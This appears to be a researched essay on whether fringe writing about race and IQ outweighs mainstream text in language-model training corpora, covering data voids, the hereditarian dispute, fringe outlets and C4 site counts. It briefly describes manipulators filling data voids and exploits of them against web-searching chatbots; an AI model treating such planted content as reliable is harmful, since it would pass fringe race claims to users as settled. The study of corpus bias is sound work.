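# Data voids and unequal volumes of fringe and mainstream text on race and IQ in language model training data

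## What a data void is, and what is disputed about race and IQ

A data void is a subject or search term on which little reliable text exists, so whoever writes about it supplies most of what other people find. The idea comes from the study of search engines. It may also apply to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn from text that software has gathered from the web, and the web holds far more text on some subjects, and by some kinds of author, than others. Race and IQ is a useful case because psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about why racial groups differ in their average scores on intelligence tests, and the subject also attracts committed advocates outside the journals. If the advocates write much more than the researchers do, their view could be the majority view in the raw web text that a model learns from. Nobody appears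 to have published a count of how much text in any body of training data takes each position, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Data voids in search engines

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void". In *Data Voids* (2018), he and danah boyd applied it to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A search for "basketball" draws on an almost endless supply of pages, but a search for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people, mostly brings up pages that weather and property sites generate for every town in the country. Anyone who built a website about the town could easily get it onto the first page of results. The first page matters most because fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second.

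The 2018 paper distinguished three types of void. In 2019 Golebiewski and boyd revised the list to five:

1. Breaking news: an event sends crowds to search for a name that had hardly any pages the day before, and manipulators publish before the news outlets do.
2. Strategic new terms: manipulators coin a phrase, surround it with their own pages and then push it into wider use.
3. Outdated terms: most authors drop a word while the public goes on searching for it.
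4. Fragmented concepts: different wordings for one matter lead to separate clusters of pages, as "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" did in 2018.
5. Problematic queries: a loaded question such as "did the Holocaust happen?" returns poor pages unless somebody writes good ones that address it.

Different motives help explain several of these. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) quotes Golebiewski and boyd's observation that manipulators have more incentive to produce such material than their opponents have to answer it.

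The best-known case concerns race. On June 17, 2015, Dylann Roof shot and killed nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. In a manifesto, he traced his beliefs to a Google search for "black on white crime", which he made after reading the Wikipedia article on Trayvon Martin, the unarmed Black teenager whom George Zimmerman shot dead in Florida in 2012. He wrote that the first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist organisation, and had pages of murders that he thought the news had ignored. According to Golebiewski and boyd, only white supremacists were making websites with that phrase. The Council was among them, and TIME reported that it had concentrated on the subject since Zimmerman's trial. Roof also drew a badly wrong conclusion about American crime from those pages. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Dylann Roof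 murdered nine people because of a lie about 'black-on-white crime'* (2018) cites FBI figures in which other white people killed 82% of white homicide victims and Black people killed 15%.

The story rests on Roof's own word. *What Happened When Dylann Roof Asked Google For Information About Race?* (KPBS, 2017), a report by the broadcaster NPR, points out that no public archive keeps old search rankings, so nobody can know what Google showed him. NPR ran the search itself in December 2016 and January 2017, some eighteen months after the murders had drawn journalists to the phrase. The Council's site was not among the top results, but several other white supremacist sites were. The void was therefore real and slow to close, whatever part it played in leading Roof to murder.

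Race and IQ is not breaking news, since the subject has been debated for decades. It belongs with the "long tail" voids that *The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) describes, where few people search at any one time and poor content slowly accumulates. It also seems to fit three of the types on the list, although this is inferred from their definitions, not measured. "Race realism" is a name that advocates give their own position and that psychologists seldom use, so it resembles a strategic new term. The concept is probably fragmented too. An education researcher writes about the "achievement gap" and an advocate about "race and IQ", so a person who searches for one phrase may never find the pages that use the other. And the blunt question of whether one race is less intelligent than another is a problematic query, because careful authors rarely put the matter in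 those words.

Scholars have written a great deal about race and IQ, whereas Harrold-Oklaunion is nearly empty. Race and IQ can therefore be a data void only in a wider sense, in which reliable text exists but there is more text of poorer quality. Whether a taboo keeps researchers away is a separate dispute. But the psychologists Turkheimer, Harden and Nisbett (2017) warned fellow progressives, in *Charles Murray is once again peddling junk science about race and IQ*, that if they refuse to engage with the science of human abilities, people who do not share their values will come to dominate it.

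### The score gaps and their cause

Researchers on both sides of the dispute agree that people in the United States who identify as Black or Hispanic score lower on average on IQ tests than people who identify as white or Asian. Turkheimer and colleagues, who criticize genetic explanations, call this simply a fact. The size of the gap is less settled. The commonly cited figure for Black and white Americans is 15 points, one standard deviation on the usual IQ scale, but Turkheimer and colleagues put it closer to 10 and shrinking. The groups' scores still overlap heavily. With a gap of 10 points and bell-shaped scores, about a quarter of the lower-scoring group scores above the other group's average.

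The dispute is over the cause. On the hereditarian claim, genes explain part of the average gap between racial groups. Arthur Jensen, a psychologist at Berkeley, gave it its modern form in 1969, when he called it a "not unreasonable hypothesis" that genetic factors were strongly implicated, words that Feldman (2014), in *Echoes of the Past*, quotes. Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), is its best-known popular defender. As Turkheimer and colleagues reconstruct his argument, it runs as follows:

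1. IQ tests measure something meaningful about people's abilities.
2. Differences between individuals in IQ are moderately heritable.
3. Racial groups differ in their average scores.
4. Genetic studies of ancestry have validated the familiar racial groupings.
5. So it is natural to assume that the differences in average scores are partly genetic.

Hereditarians also point to adoption. On their reading, set out in *Racial IQ Differences among Transracial Adoptees*, East Asian children adopted by white parents still have the highest average IQ, followed by white and then Black children adopted by white parents. They conclude that differences between homes cannot explain the gaps.

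The environmental claim is that the gaps come wholly or almost wholly from circumstances and testing. Its defenders point to the many differences between Black and white Americans' lives, including income, chronic illness, neighbourhood safety and school quality. They then show that circumstances can change scores by enough to account for the gaps. Average IQ in the United States rose 18 points between 1948 and 2002, far too fast for genetic change, and Turkheimer and colleagues add that adoption from a poor family into a better-off one is associated with gains of 12 to 18 points. *The uncanny return of the race concept* cites adoption research as evidence that a move into the more advantaged group more than makes up the gap, so the two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of study. Defenders of the environmental claim sometimes overstate what the rise over time proves. It shows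 that environments can shift an average by more than the present gap, but it doesn't establish that they produced the gap.

Specialist opinion is not evenly split. Lala and Feldman (2024), who reject the hereditarian claim, write in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* that most geneticists criticised Jensen at the time, and that about 93% of human genetic variation lies within populations and only about 4% between continents. Turkheimer and colleagues see no reason at present to attribute any significant part of the IQ gap to genes, and they believe a fairly wide consensus of behavioural scientists shares this view. They grant that some well-informed scientists hold views closer to Murray's.

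The step from Murray's second premise to his conclusion needs the most care. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that goes with genetic differences between its members, or H² = V_G / V_P. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Why high within-group heritability tell us nothing about group differences*, uses wheat to explain the difficulty. A farmer sows the same mixture of seed in two fields. The soil is uniform within each field, so the plants in a field differ in size mostly because their genes differ, and heritability there is high. But one field has better soil, and since both received the same mixture, the difference between their average plant sizes comes entirely from the soil.

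The gap between two groups' average scores can be written as ΔG + ΔE, a genetic part plus an environmental part. Heritability within a group depends only on how members vary around their own group's average, so it does not depend on ΔG or ΔE. A heritability of 80% in both groups is therefore compatible with a gap that is all genetic, all environmental or anything between, and even with a genetic difference that favours the lower-scoring group.

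Hereditarians have an answer to this. *Genetic and environmental contributions to population group differences*, a 2007 twin study, puts heritability at 50 to 80% among white people in rich countries, reports similar values from the smaller data on East Asians and Black Americans, and raises the question of whether the same mix of influences also produces the differences between groups. At a heritability of 80% and a standard deviation of 15 points, environmental differences within a group account for a standard deviation of only about 6.7 points. If the same environmental influences operate between groups, a wholly environmental gap of 15 points would require average environments more than two of these deviations apart, which seems like a lot. At a heritability of 50% and a gap of 10 points, though, the required difference is a little under one deviation, which is plausible for two groups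 with such different histories. More importantly, the calculation assumes that whatever separates the groups also varies within them, which was not true of the soil in the wheat fields. Height is 80 to 90% heritable, yet the average height of eleven-year-old Japanese boys rose by more than five inches in fifty years.

In *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups*, Schraiber and Edge (2024) examined several methods that seem to connect the two quantities and defended the conclusion in their title. Fuerst and Warne called that title misleading in *When heritability within groups is informative about differences among groups*, a comment they posted elsewhere after the journal declined to print it. If heritability within groups cannot establish the hereditarian claim, as the wheat-field objection holds, it cannot refute that claim either, so the environmental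 claim needs its own evidence.

### From web text to a chatbot's answer

A language model's training begins with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves copies. Developers take billions of these pages, delete duplicates, and remove spam and other unwanted text with quality filters, which are rules or small classifiers. They usually add books, computer code and reference works. This combined text is the pretraining corpus. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model.

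This procedure favours predictions that match frequencies in the text. If 70% of the passages containing some phrase go on to assert a claim, 30% go on to deny it, and nothing else distinguishes the two groups, the model's average error is lowest when it predicts the assertion with probability 0.7. Usually, other features do distinguish them. For example, a forum post and a journal abstract differ from their first lines onward, and a model can learn to continue each in its own style.

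A base model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. This post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it can change the model's tone, how readily it refuses, and often its standard answer on subjects the developer considers sensitive.

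The hypothesis about race and IQ can now take a more exact form. By a fringe source is meant an outlet that writes on the subject outside ordinary scholarly or editorial checks, and by a mainstream source a journal, professional body, encyclopedia or news outlet that has them. The words describe the outlet and not the claim, so a hereditarian paper in an ordinary peer-reviewed journal is mainstream text. The hypothesis has three links:

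1. On the web, fringe text about race and IQ outnumbers mainstream text.
2. The imbalance survives crawling and filtering and is still there in the pretraining corpus.
3. The model's answers follow the imbalance.

Each can fail while the others hold. Advocates may be conspicuous yet produce less text than encyclopedias, newspapers and journals. Filters may also remove the imbalance. In a hypothetical case where fringe sources supply 80% of the text on the subject, and a filter keeps 10% of fringe text and 40% of mainstream text, the corpus contains equal amounts of each. Fringe text may also dominate the corpus without affecting the model's answers, because the model has learned to distinguish between kinds of source or because post-training has taught it to answer differently.

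A void of this kind would differ somewhat from a void in search. Rank matters in search, so a single page can dominate the results for a phrase. In 2004, a group of search consultants held a contest to top Google's results for the nonsense phrase "nigritude ultramarine", and a blogger named Anil Dash won with one post that his readers linked to. In training, the volume of text and the number of times developers repeat it should matter more. A search void is also specific to a phrase, whereas a model may apply what it learned from pages on the "achievement gap" to a question about race and IQ. Finally, new pages can fill a search void within hours, but what a model learned in training doesn't change until developers train it again.

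The largest difference is that a results page shows readers its sources, and a person may notice that they are all blogs and obscure forums. Roof, for example, could name the first site he came to. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that a chatbot's answer hides these warning signs even when the chatbot has searched the web and can cite pages. A model that answers from its training alone has no list of pages to show. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines of Roof's day never told people that there was not enough information. A chatbot can also produce a fluent paragraph without indicating whether its training corpus held ten pages on the question or ten million.

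## Who writes about race and IQ, and how much

Researchers have counted some of the journal articles on race and IQ and some of the preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review. They do not appear to have counted newsletters, podcasts and forum threads, where an advocate can publish every day. The existing counts alone give little support to the hypothesis that fringe sources supply most of the text on the subject. They suggest at most a few dozen hereditarian articles a year, many of them in mainstream journals. If the hypothesis is right, most of the fringe text must come from informal outlets.

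### Fringe outlets and their funders

*Mankind Quarterly* is the oldest of the specialised journals. According to the online science magazine Undark, it first appeared in 1961 to widespread condemnation and still publishes race science more than sixty years later. Some early contributors held senior academic posts, including Henry Garrett, who chaired the psychology department at Columbia University. The journal reached volume 62 in 2022, or roughly 250 issues at four per volume.

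*A Bibliography of Racial Hereditarian Research*, by Bird, Jackson and Winston, lists many of the journal's articles with their page numbers, which give an idea of the journal's size. An article in the last issue of volume 60 ended on page 486, and one in the last issue of volume 61 ended on page 1,024. At an assumed 400 words a page, a volume holds roughly 200,000 to 400,000 words. Much of that text has nothing to do with race and IQ. For example, the list includes articles on ethnic differences in success at darts and cricket, and a series on regional differences within Italy, Spain and Mexico.

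The Pioneer Fund, an American foundation, paid for some of the research. *Mainstreaming Scientific Racism* (2022), a conference talk, names Hans Eysenck, Arthur Jensen and J. Philippe Rushton among the researchers who received support from the fund and published in *Mankind Quarterly*. Rushton was a psychologist at the University of Western Ontario. According to Science for the People's *The Last Refuge of Scoundrels*, he was a tenured professor while he headed the Pioneer Fund for the last decade of his life, wrote for *Mankind Quarterly* and spoke at conferences of American Renaissance, a white nationalist organisation.

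Hope not Hate, a British anti-racism group, has investigated a newer backer, the Human Diversity Foundation. *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’*, an opinion article in Scientific American, cites an October 2024 Guardian exposé which reported that a network devoted to spreading race science had received years of funding from Silicon Valley. The amount of text such money produces depends on how it is spent. A research grant may lead to a single paper, while the same sum could employ a magazine writer for a year.

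Newer outlets cost less to run. In 2014 Emil Kirkegaard and Davide Piffer founded OpenPsych, a group of three online journals that charge neither authors nor readers. Work of this kind also appears on preprint servers. Evan Giangrande of the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre, searched four large archives for work by anyone who had published in *Mankind Quarterly* between 2014 and the spring of 2024. *Are preprint servers inadvertently legitimizing scientific racism?* (Petrova, 2026) reports that he found 79 preprints. 42 of them dealt with behavioural differences between groups, mostly in intelligence or educational attainment, and 31 of those 42 discussed genetics. The search missed authors who had never written for *Mankind Quarterly*, so the true number is presumably higher, but even several times 42 papers would be a small body of text.

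Magazines and newsletters can produce much more, partly because one argument can be used again and again. Bo Winegard wrote an article for the online magazine *Aporia* titled "Pinker is wrong: We should 'go there'", a reply to a case for avoiding the subject that the psychologist Steven Pinker had set out. He then discussed his article on the magazine's podcast, in Winegard and Carl's *Pinker and "not going there"*. A rejection can provide material too. After the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, declined a commentary that Noah Carl had written with Winegard, Carl mentioned the refusal in an *Aporia* article attacking a later paper in the same journal. The supposed ban on the subject has become a subject in its own right. Kirkegaard, in *How Taboos Affect Science*, says that *Aporia* "has published a lot" about such taboos, and the commentator Richard Hanania took up the race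 and IQ taboo in his newsletter in August 2026, in *Do People "Not Understand Overlapping Bell Curves"?*

White nationalist websites add to the volume of hereditarian text. Bird, Jackson and Winston (2024), in *Confronting Scientific Racism in Psychology*, report that current hereditarian authors have contributed to VDARE, an anti-immigration site, and to the Unz Review, which promotes Holocaust denial. Users of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront frequently discuss their work. The paper cites examples but does not count threads or posts, so it does not show how much of this text exists.

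Informal outlets probably matter because of how much text they can produce. A newsletter writer who published one 1,500-word post on race and IQ every week would produce 78,000 words a year, nearly as much as ten journal articles of 8,000 words each. Readers' comments may be longer than the post itself. A few dozen writers like this would produce more text each year than all the hereditarian journal articles that critics have listed. A count would have to establish whether a few dozen such writers exist and how regularly they write about this subject.

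### What mainstream sources write

Roberts, Bareket-Shavit and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Inequality in Psychological Research*, searched more than 26,000 empirical articles published between 1974 and 2018 in leading journals of cognitive, developmental and social psychology. According to Stanford News (2020), few of these articles highlighted race. This doesn't establish a data void on race and IQ, because the search concerned race in general and covered broad fields rather than the specialist literature on intelligence.

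*Race Science in Mainstream Psychology, 1960-2010* (Hicks and Lobato, 2024) used text mining, which picks out groups of words that tend to occur together, to compare mainstream behavioural science journals with *Mankind Quarterly*. The study found two distinct bodies of race science writing, one mainly in *Mankind Quarterly* and another, focused on race and intelligence, that was more prevalent in mainstream psychology journals, especially *Intelligence* and *Personality and Individual Differences*. At least until 2010, then, scholarly writing about race and IQ did not depend on a fringe journal. However, a study of vocabulary can't show what share of those articles supported the hereditarian claim, because its critics and defenders use many of the same words.

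Critics have also written a good deal. Bird and his co-authors compiled a separate bibliography of critical responses to hereditarian work, which they cite as evidence that scientists debate the subject vigorously. Professional bodies write less often. In 2021 the American Psychological Association (APA) apologised to people of colour and acknowledged psychology's history of scientific racism. In 2020 the University of Western Ontario disavowed Rushton's work as "deeply flawed from a scientific standpoint" (quoted in Retraction Watch, 2020). Such statements carry authority, but they are short, and an institution seldom has reason to publish a second one. An encyclopedia is similarly limited because its editors revise one article on a subject for years, whereas a newsletter writer publishes a new post each time. However, other websites may copy the encyclopedia's article many times.

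News outlets usually cover the subject in response to events. McIntire (2026), *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*, reported in the New York Times that fringe researchers had obtained data from a federal study of children's brain development and used it for at least 16 papers. Such reports tend to focus on the researchers' conduct and backers, and may not explain why geneticists reject their claims. Other articles address the science. The Scientific American article says that iodine deficiency in childhood lowers IQ by about 12 points, and that average IQ in Kenya rose by 26.3 points between 1984 and 1998.

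The same article quotes what Google told Wired about its AI-written search summaries: for some queries, "there may not be a lot of high quality web content available". Google has an interest in blaming the web for problems with its summaries, but its description fits what Golebiewski and boyd call a problematic query.

### Why outlet and claim need separate labels

Fringe claims about race and IQ often appear in mainstream journals. Bird and colleagues found hereditarian articles most often in the ordinary scholarly journals *Intelligence*, *Personality and Individual Differences* and *Evolutionary Psychological Science*, as well as in *Mankind Quarterly* and OpenPsych. In 2012 *Personality and Individual Differences* published a special issue in honour of Richard Lynn, a psychologist known for his estimates of national IQs. *Journals that published Richard Lynn’s racist ‘research’ articles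 should retract them* (Samorodnitsky, Bird and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contributors gave him a ceremonial sword and a pair of horns at a dinner in London.

Conferences show the same mixture. Undark (2025) describes a society of intelligence researchers that regularly gave Jensen, Rushton and others a platform. At its 2002 meeting, the two men attributed about half of the Black-white gap to genes. The psychologists Joseph Fagan and Cynthia Holland had also presented evidence to the society that racial differences disappear when test takers have had equal access to the information being tested.

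Some authors also publish in both fringe and mainstream outlets. Edward Dutton has written for VDARE and *Mankind Quarterly*, and he wrote the entry on Rushton in the *Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science*, which the academic publisher Springer issued in 2021. Sorting text by outlet alone would put that entry with the mainstream and Dutton's other work with the fringe. Critics of hereditarian work also publish outside mainstream outlets. *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science* (Hicks, 2024) criticises hereditarian authors at length, with footnotes and a full list of references, but it appeared on a personal blog and nobody reviewed it, so on a strict reading it comes from a fringe source.

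Four examples show the possible combinations:

| Outlet | Supports the hereditarian claim | Criticises it |
|---|---|---|
| With ordinary scholarly checks | Pesta and colleagues' 2020 meta-analysis in *Intelligence* | *Race, Ethnicity, and the Scarr-Rowe Hypothesis*, a reply to it in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* |
| Without them | Many of the preprints in Giangrande's search | Hicks's blog post |

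Pesta and colleagues concluded that intelligence is equally heritable across American racial groups and claimed that this supports the hereditarian position. A reply to their article is subtitled "A Cautionary Example of Fringe Science Entering the Mainstream". Whether an outlet is fringe or mainstream can therefore be disputed, and *Mankind Quarterly* is even harder to label because it has the form of a peer-reviewed journal. A count would also need a label for neutral text, such as a report of test scores with no claim about their cause.

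Reprints also make it harder to classify text as mainstream or fringe. American Renaissance republished a 2016 review article from *Intelligence* on falling IQ scores and a 2018 paper from *Personality and Individual Differences* on why couples of European descent adopt children from Africa and Asia. Even when the wording is identical, the journal copy counts as mainstream text and the reprint as fringe.

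### How many hereditarian articles there are

In the best-known count, Bird and colleagues found more than 350 journal articles and books published from 2012 to the beginning of 2023, or about 32 a year. They counted work claiming, in whole or in part, that folk racial categories are biologically meaningful and that racial differences in test scores, education, income and crime come partly or mainly from genes.

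The rules for inclusion are broad. They cover work that uses nations, latitude or skin reflectance as stand-ins for race, work that cites or uses Lynn's national IQ data, and articles about the taboo. The list includes a paper on intelligence in primates and another on the psychological origins of the industrial revolution. Bird and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive, so it could omit relevant papers as well as include irrelevant ones.

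Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the research, re-examined the list in *Content meta-analysis of a racial hereditarian research “bibliography”* (2025). They rated its 268 peer-reviewed articles on whether each one used folk racial categories, treated race as biologically real, and attributed differences between races to selection or genes. Only 23% met all three criteria in every rater's judgement, and 30% were unambiguously unrelated to the research programme. The largest share, 37%, came from one niche journal, presumably *Mankind Quarterly*.

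Their headline figure of 23% is low because it requires complete agreement among the raters on every criterion. On this test, about 62 articles are clearly hereditarian, about 80 clearly are not, and the remaining 126 or so (47%) are partly hereditarian or in dispute. The list spans roughly eleven years, so it includes between 6 and 17 hereditarian articles a year, depending on how many of the disputed ones count. Both teams had a stake in the result. Bird and colleagues wanted the APA to act against such research, and several members of the recount team had their own articles on the list.

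The disagreement matters less for estimating volume, though, than it did to the two teams. Seventeen articles of 8,000 words come to 136,000 words a year, and all 32 items would come to about 256,000 if each were an article of that length. A handful of productive newsletter writers could match either total. The journals may still matter out of proportion to their word counts, because advocates elsewhere quote and summarise them.

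### Who gains from writing about it

An advocate can attract readers, subscribers and argument with each new post. Most psychologists and geneticists study something else, and writing an article about race and IQ would take time from work that their colleagues value more. Writing about the subject may also be risky. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a survey in which 4 to 11% of faculty at American four-year colleges had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research on any subject.

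Those who do write about race and IQ aren't all rewarded equally. In Cato Unbound's *The Chilling Effect of IQ Taboos*, the psychologist Stephen Ceci attributes racial differences in IQ scores to the different circumstances of Black and white Americans. He says this view brings him praise, invitations to speak and write, and sales of his books to university courses, while colleagues who disagree face ostracism and sometimes threats to their tenure. If Ceci's experience is typical, academia rewards some writing that supports environmental explanations and discourages hereditarian writing. This would tilt mainstream text toward environmental explanations and perhaps lead hereditarians to publish in their own outlets.

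Some critics decline to write for reasons other than their careers. *The Equality Paradox* (Tezuka 2026), a pseudonymous article against the taboo, quotes Eric Turkheimer, one of the best-known opponents of the hereditarian claim, calling the research on group differences a "miserable literature" and refusing to review it in detail. Hicks objects on principle that even a study designed to refute the hereditarian claim implies that a natural racial hierarchy is still an open scientific possibility. He also draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument that the public takes up and exaggerates research supporting racial inequality but plays down research that challenges it. A critic who accepts both points has good reason to stay silent, but Turkheimer and his co-authors warned in 2017 that silence leaves the discussion to the other side.

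*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) gives the best measure of how academic psychologists regard the subject. The team first interviewed 41 scholars to find conclusions that colleagues considered taboo. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 American universities to rate ten of these conclusions, and 470 answered at least some questions. One of the ten was that genetic differences explain at least 10% of the variance in "race differences in intelligence test scores".

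For each conclusion, the professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true, how reluctant they would be to share their view in a professional setting, and how strongly scholars should be discouraged from testing it. The genetic conclusion had the highest average for discouragement, 22.5. A claim about the evolution of sexual coercion came next at 18.2, and the other eight ranged from 5.9 to 11.2. Even the highest average is well below the midpoint, so the typical respondent did not favour strong discouragement. Answers varied more on the genetic conclusion than on any other, which suggests that a minority wanted a lot of discouragement while many wanted little or none.

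The genetic conclusion ranked only sixth of the ten for self-censorship, with an average of 40. Race and IQ was therefore the most taboo subject by discouragement but not by self-censorship, although Kirkegaard's *Aporia* article says the survey confirmed it as the most taboo overall. Professors who thought the conclusion true were more reluctant to share their view than those who thought it false. Across all ten subjects, professors worried most about attacks on social media and ostracism by their peers, and much less about losing their jobs. Tenured professors censored themselves as much as untenured ones, presumably because tenure does not protect them from their colleagues' disapproval.

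The survey is limited as evidence about volume. Only about one in ten of the invited professors took part, and people who hide their views may also avoid surveys about them, though the sample closely matched the wider population in age, gender, rank and politics. The research team included people with known positions on the dispute, among them Winegard, who writes for *Aporia*, and Ceci, who rejects the hereditarian claim. More importantly, the question about reluctance concerned what professors would say at an event such as a conference, not how much they had published or would publish if nobody objected.

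### Whether a taboo keeps researchers away

In *The Mythical Taboo on Race and Intelligence*, Jackson and Winston (2021) argue that the taboo is a myth because researchers have extensively published, cited and discussed hereditarian work since 1969. In their view, hereditarians have exaggerated their accounts of threats, denunciations and lost jobs. Carl and Woodley of Menie (2024) reply that the taboo is real. They defend their use of expert surveys and of a database of controversies they had compiled, and present further evidence, including journal rejections.

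Tezuka retells two of those cases. One journal turned down a paper on group differences because it might "lead to or enhance political controversies", and the managing editor explained that this was not a judgement of its quality. Another editor preferred not to publish on a politically sensitive issue. Some scholars also call openly for restriction. In 2023, nineteen authors recommended in the *Hastings Center Report* that journals not publish comparisons of racial or ancestral groups on sensitive traits without a compelling justification. Tezuka also describes how the University of British Columbia placed John Sherman, a chemistry professor, on leave in 2022 after he said that racial groups perform unequally on IQ tests, though he had taken no position on the cause. A taboo that broad would discourage plain descriptions of the score gaps as well as arguments for a genetic explanation.

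The two sides are partly measuring different things. Hundreds of published articles show that there is no complete ban, but not how many more would have been published if editors had ignored politics. Rejection letters prove that some editors did consider politics, but nobody can tell how much text this kept out without a rejection rate for comparable papers on other subjects. The available evidence seems to fit a middle position, in which hereditarians can publish in several mainstream journals but face social penalties for it.

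If Jackson and Winston are right, mainstream sources hold plenty of text about race and IQ, both for and against the hereditarian claim. Fringe outlets would have to publish far more to exceed it, and removing those outlets from a corpus would leave many hereditarian articles in it. If Carl and Woodley of Menie are right that the subject is taboo, mainstream sources hold less text on it than they otherwise would, and especially little from hereditarians. Some of the missing text would appear elsewhere, as Carl's complaint about the *Hastings Center Report* did in *Aporia*. A taboo would thus raise the hereditarian share of what fringe outlets publish and lower it in journals.

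Tezuka cites one narrow tally covering both sides, a 2024 list by Gregory Connor and the hereditarian researcher John Fuerst. It includes ten recent studies that collected or analysed data on the causes of the gaps, along with three commentaries, and supporters of hereditarianism wrote all thirteen. Tezuka says opponents, by contrast, regard such studies with contempt and have mainly tried to prevent them. The list fits Turkheimer's refusal to take part, but it comes from one side and leaves out older work such as Fagan and Holland's. Because it focuses on new data, it also excludes most of what critics write, which consists of reviews, replies and explanations of why the hereditarian inference fails. A language model learns from that writing as much as from a table of results, so a large majority of the text it learns from could be critical even if hereditarians wrote all ten studies.

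## How to count the text in a training corpus

To test whether the web contains more fringe than mainstream text about race and IQ, somebody would have to collect that text and count how much comes from each kind of source. Nobody appears to have published such a count, by outlet or by claim, for the web or for any training corpus. Journalists and researchers have counted related things, such as how much text each website contributes to a corpus and how many pages contain hate speech, but these figures are of little use for race and IQ. Several large corpora now come with free search tools, so a small team could probably do the count.

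### Site ranks in C4

The best-known figures come from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web text that Google made for training language models. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), C4 began as the April 2019 snapshot from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and distributes them for free. Google's filters cut the English part of that snapshot from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion, spread over 365 million documents.

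In April 2023 the Washington Post ranked the sites in C4 by the number of tokens each supplied. Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds* reports that Wikipedia came second, the New York Times fourth and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 27,505th. The anti-immigration site VDARE came 993rd, according to metehanai's *[FREE TOOL] Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*. This source is a newsletter post about search rankings, but a Guardian article preserved as News Sniffer's *Fresh concerns raised over sources of training material for AI systems* also puts VDARE among the 1,000 largest sites.

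| Site | Rank in C4 | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| wikipedia.org | 2nd | 300 million |
| nytimes.com | 4th | 90 million |
| vdare.com | 993rd | a few million (estimate) |
| stormfront.org | 27,505th | half a million (estimate) |

The first two token counts follow from Gizmodo's figures of 0.19% and 0.06% of the corpus. The other two are rough interpolations between sites with known totals. *Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset* (Tietze, 2023) lists 55 million tokens for the site ranked 11th and 190,000 for the one ranked 106,350th.

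VDARE ranked 993rd among some 15 million sites, but it probably supplied only one or two percent as much text as Wikipedia. More importantly, neither figure shows how much of a site's text is about race and IQ. Suppose VDARE had 4 million tokens, 5% of them on the subject, and Wikipedia had 300 million, 0.05% of them on the subject. VDARE would then supply 200,000 tokens on race and IQ and Wikipedia 150,000. If only 2% of VDARE's text dealt with the subject, its rank would be the same, but it would supply 80,000 tokens, far fewer than Wikipedia.

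The large sites also hold little of the total text. Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources* describes how the Post's journalists first planned to sort the top 1,000 sites by hand, then learned that these accounted for only 8% of the tokens. They obtained the full list of 15.7 million domains instead. Similarweb, a web analytics firm, helped them categorize about two-thirds of the domains, but the rest could not be categorized, often because the sites had gone offline. Gizmodo mentions half a million personal blogs in the data. If most fringe writing on race and IQ appears on small sites, a list of the largest sites will miss it, along with local newspapers and university pages.

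C4 also contains nothing published after April 2019, so it omits many later newsletter posts and magazine articles by advocates. It supplied only 15% of the pretraining data for LLaMA, the Meta model that prompted much of the interest in C4, so a site's rank in C4 may differ from its rank in a model's full training data.

The figure for Stormfront suggests that a corpus can contain far less fringe text than people have written. *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language* (2023) describes a collection of 4.3 million posts and over 230 million words, or about 53 words a post. The collection includes an archive of 751,980 Stormfront posts. If those posts were of average length, they would total about 40 million words, perhaps eighty times as much text as C4 contains from the forum.

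### Counts of hate speech and unreliable news

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) used three methods to look for hate speech in Common Crawl itself. They took a random 1% of the files in a 2020 crawl, which gave them 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. A neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.24% of the pages, and a simpler statistical classifier flagged 4.02%. The third method flagged pages with at least three matches to a list of hateful words and phrases, which came to 6.38%.

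The percentages are similar, but the methods flagged different kinds of content. The word list mostly caught racial slurs, while many of the neural network's hits were pornographic pages that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The statistical classifier also flagged debates about racial supremacy. The word-list percentage also depends heavily on the threshold, since 17.78% of pages had at least one match but 1.16% had ten or more.

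None of these methods would work well for text on race and IQ. A hereditarian article in a polite magazine might contain no slurs, while a historian's article against racism might quote several. A debate about racial supremacy presumably includes people who reject it.

Luccioni and Viviano cite a finding by Gehman and colleagues of more than 300,000 documents from unreliable news sites and banned Reddit communities. They describe this as a finding about Common Crawl, but Gehman and colleagues appear to have examined smaller collections of pages that Reddit users had linked to. In the Post's ranking of sites in C4, the Russian state broadcaster RT was 65th and the right-wing site Breitbart was 159th. Such sites therefore supplied a lot of text, but the ranking doesn't identify what the text was about.

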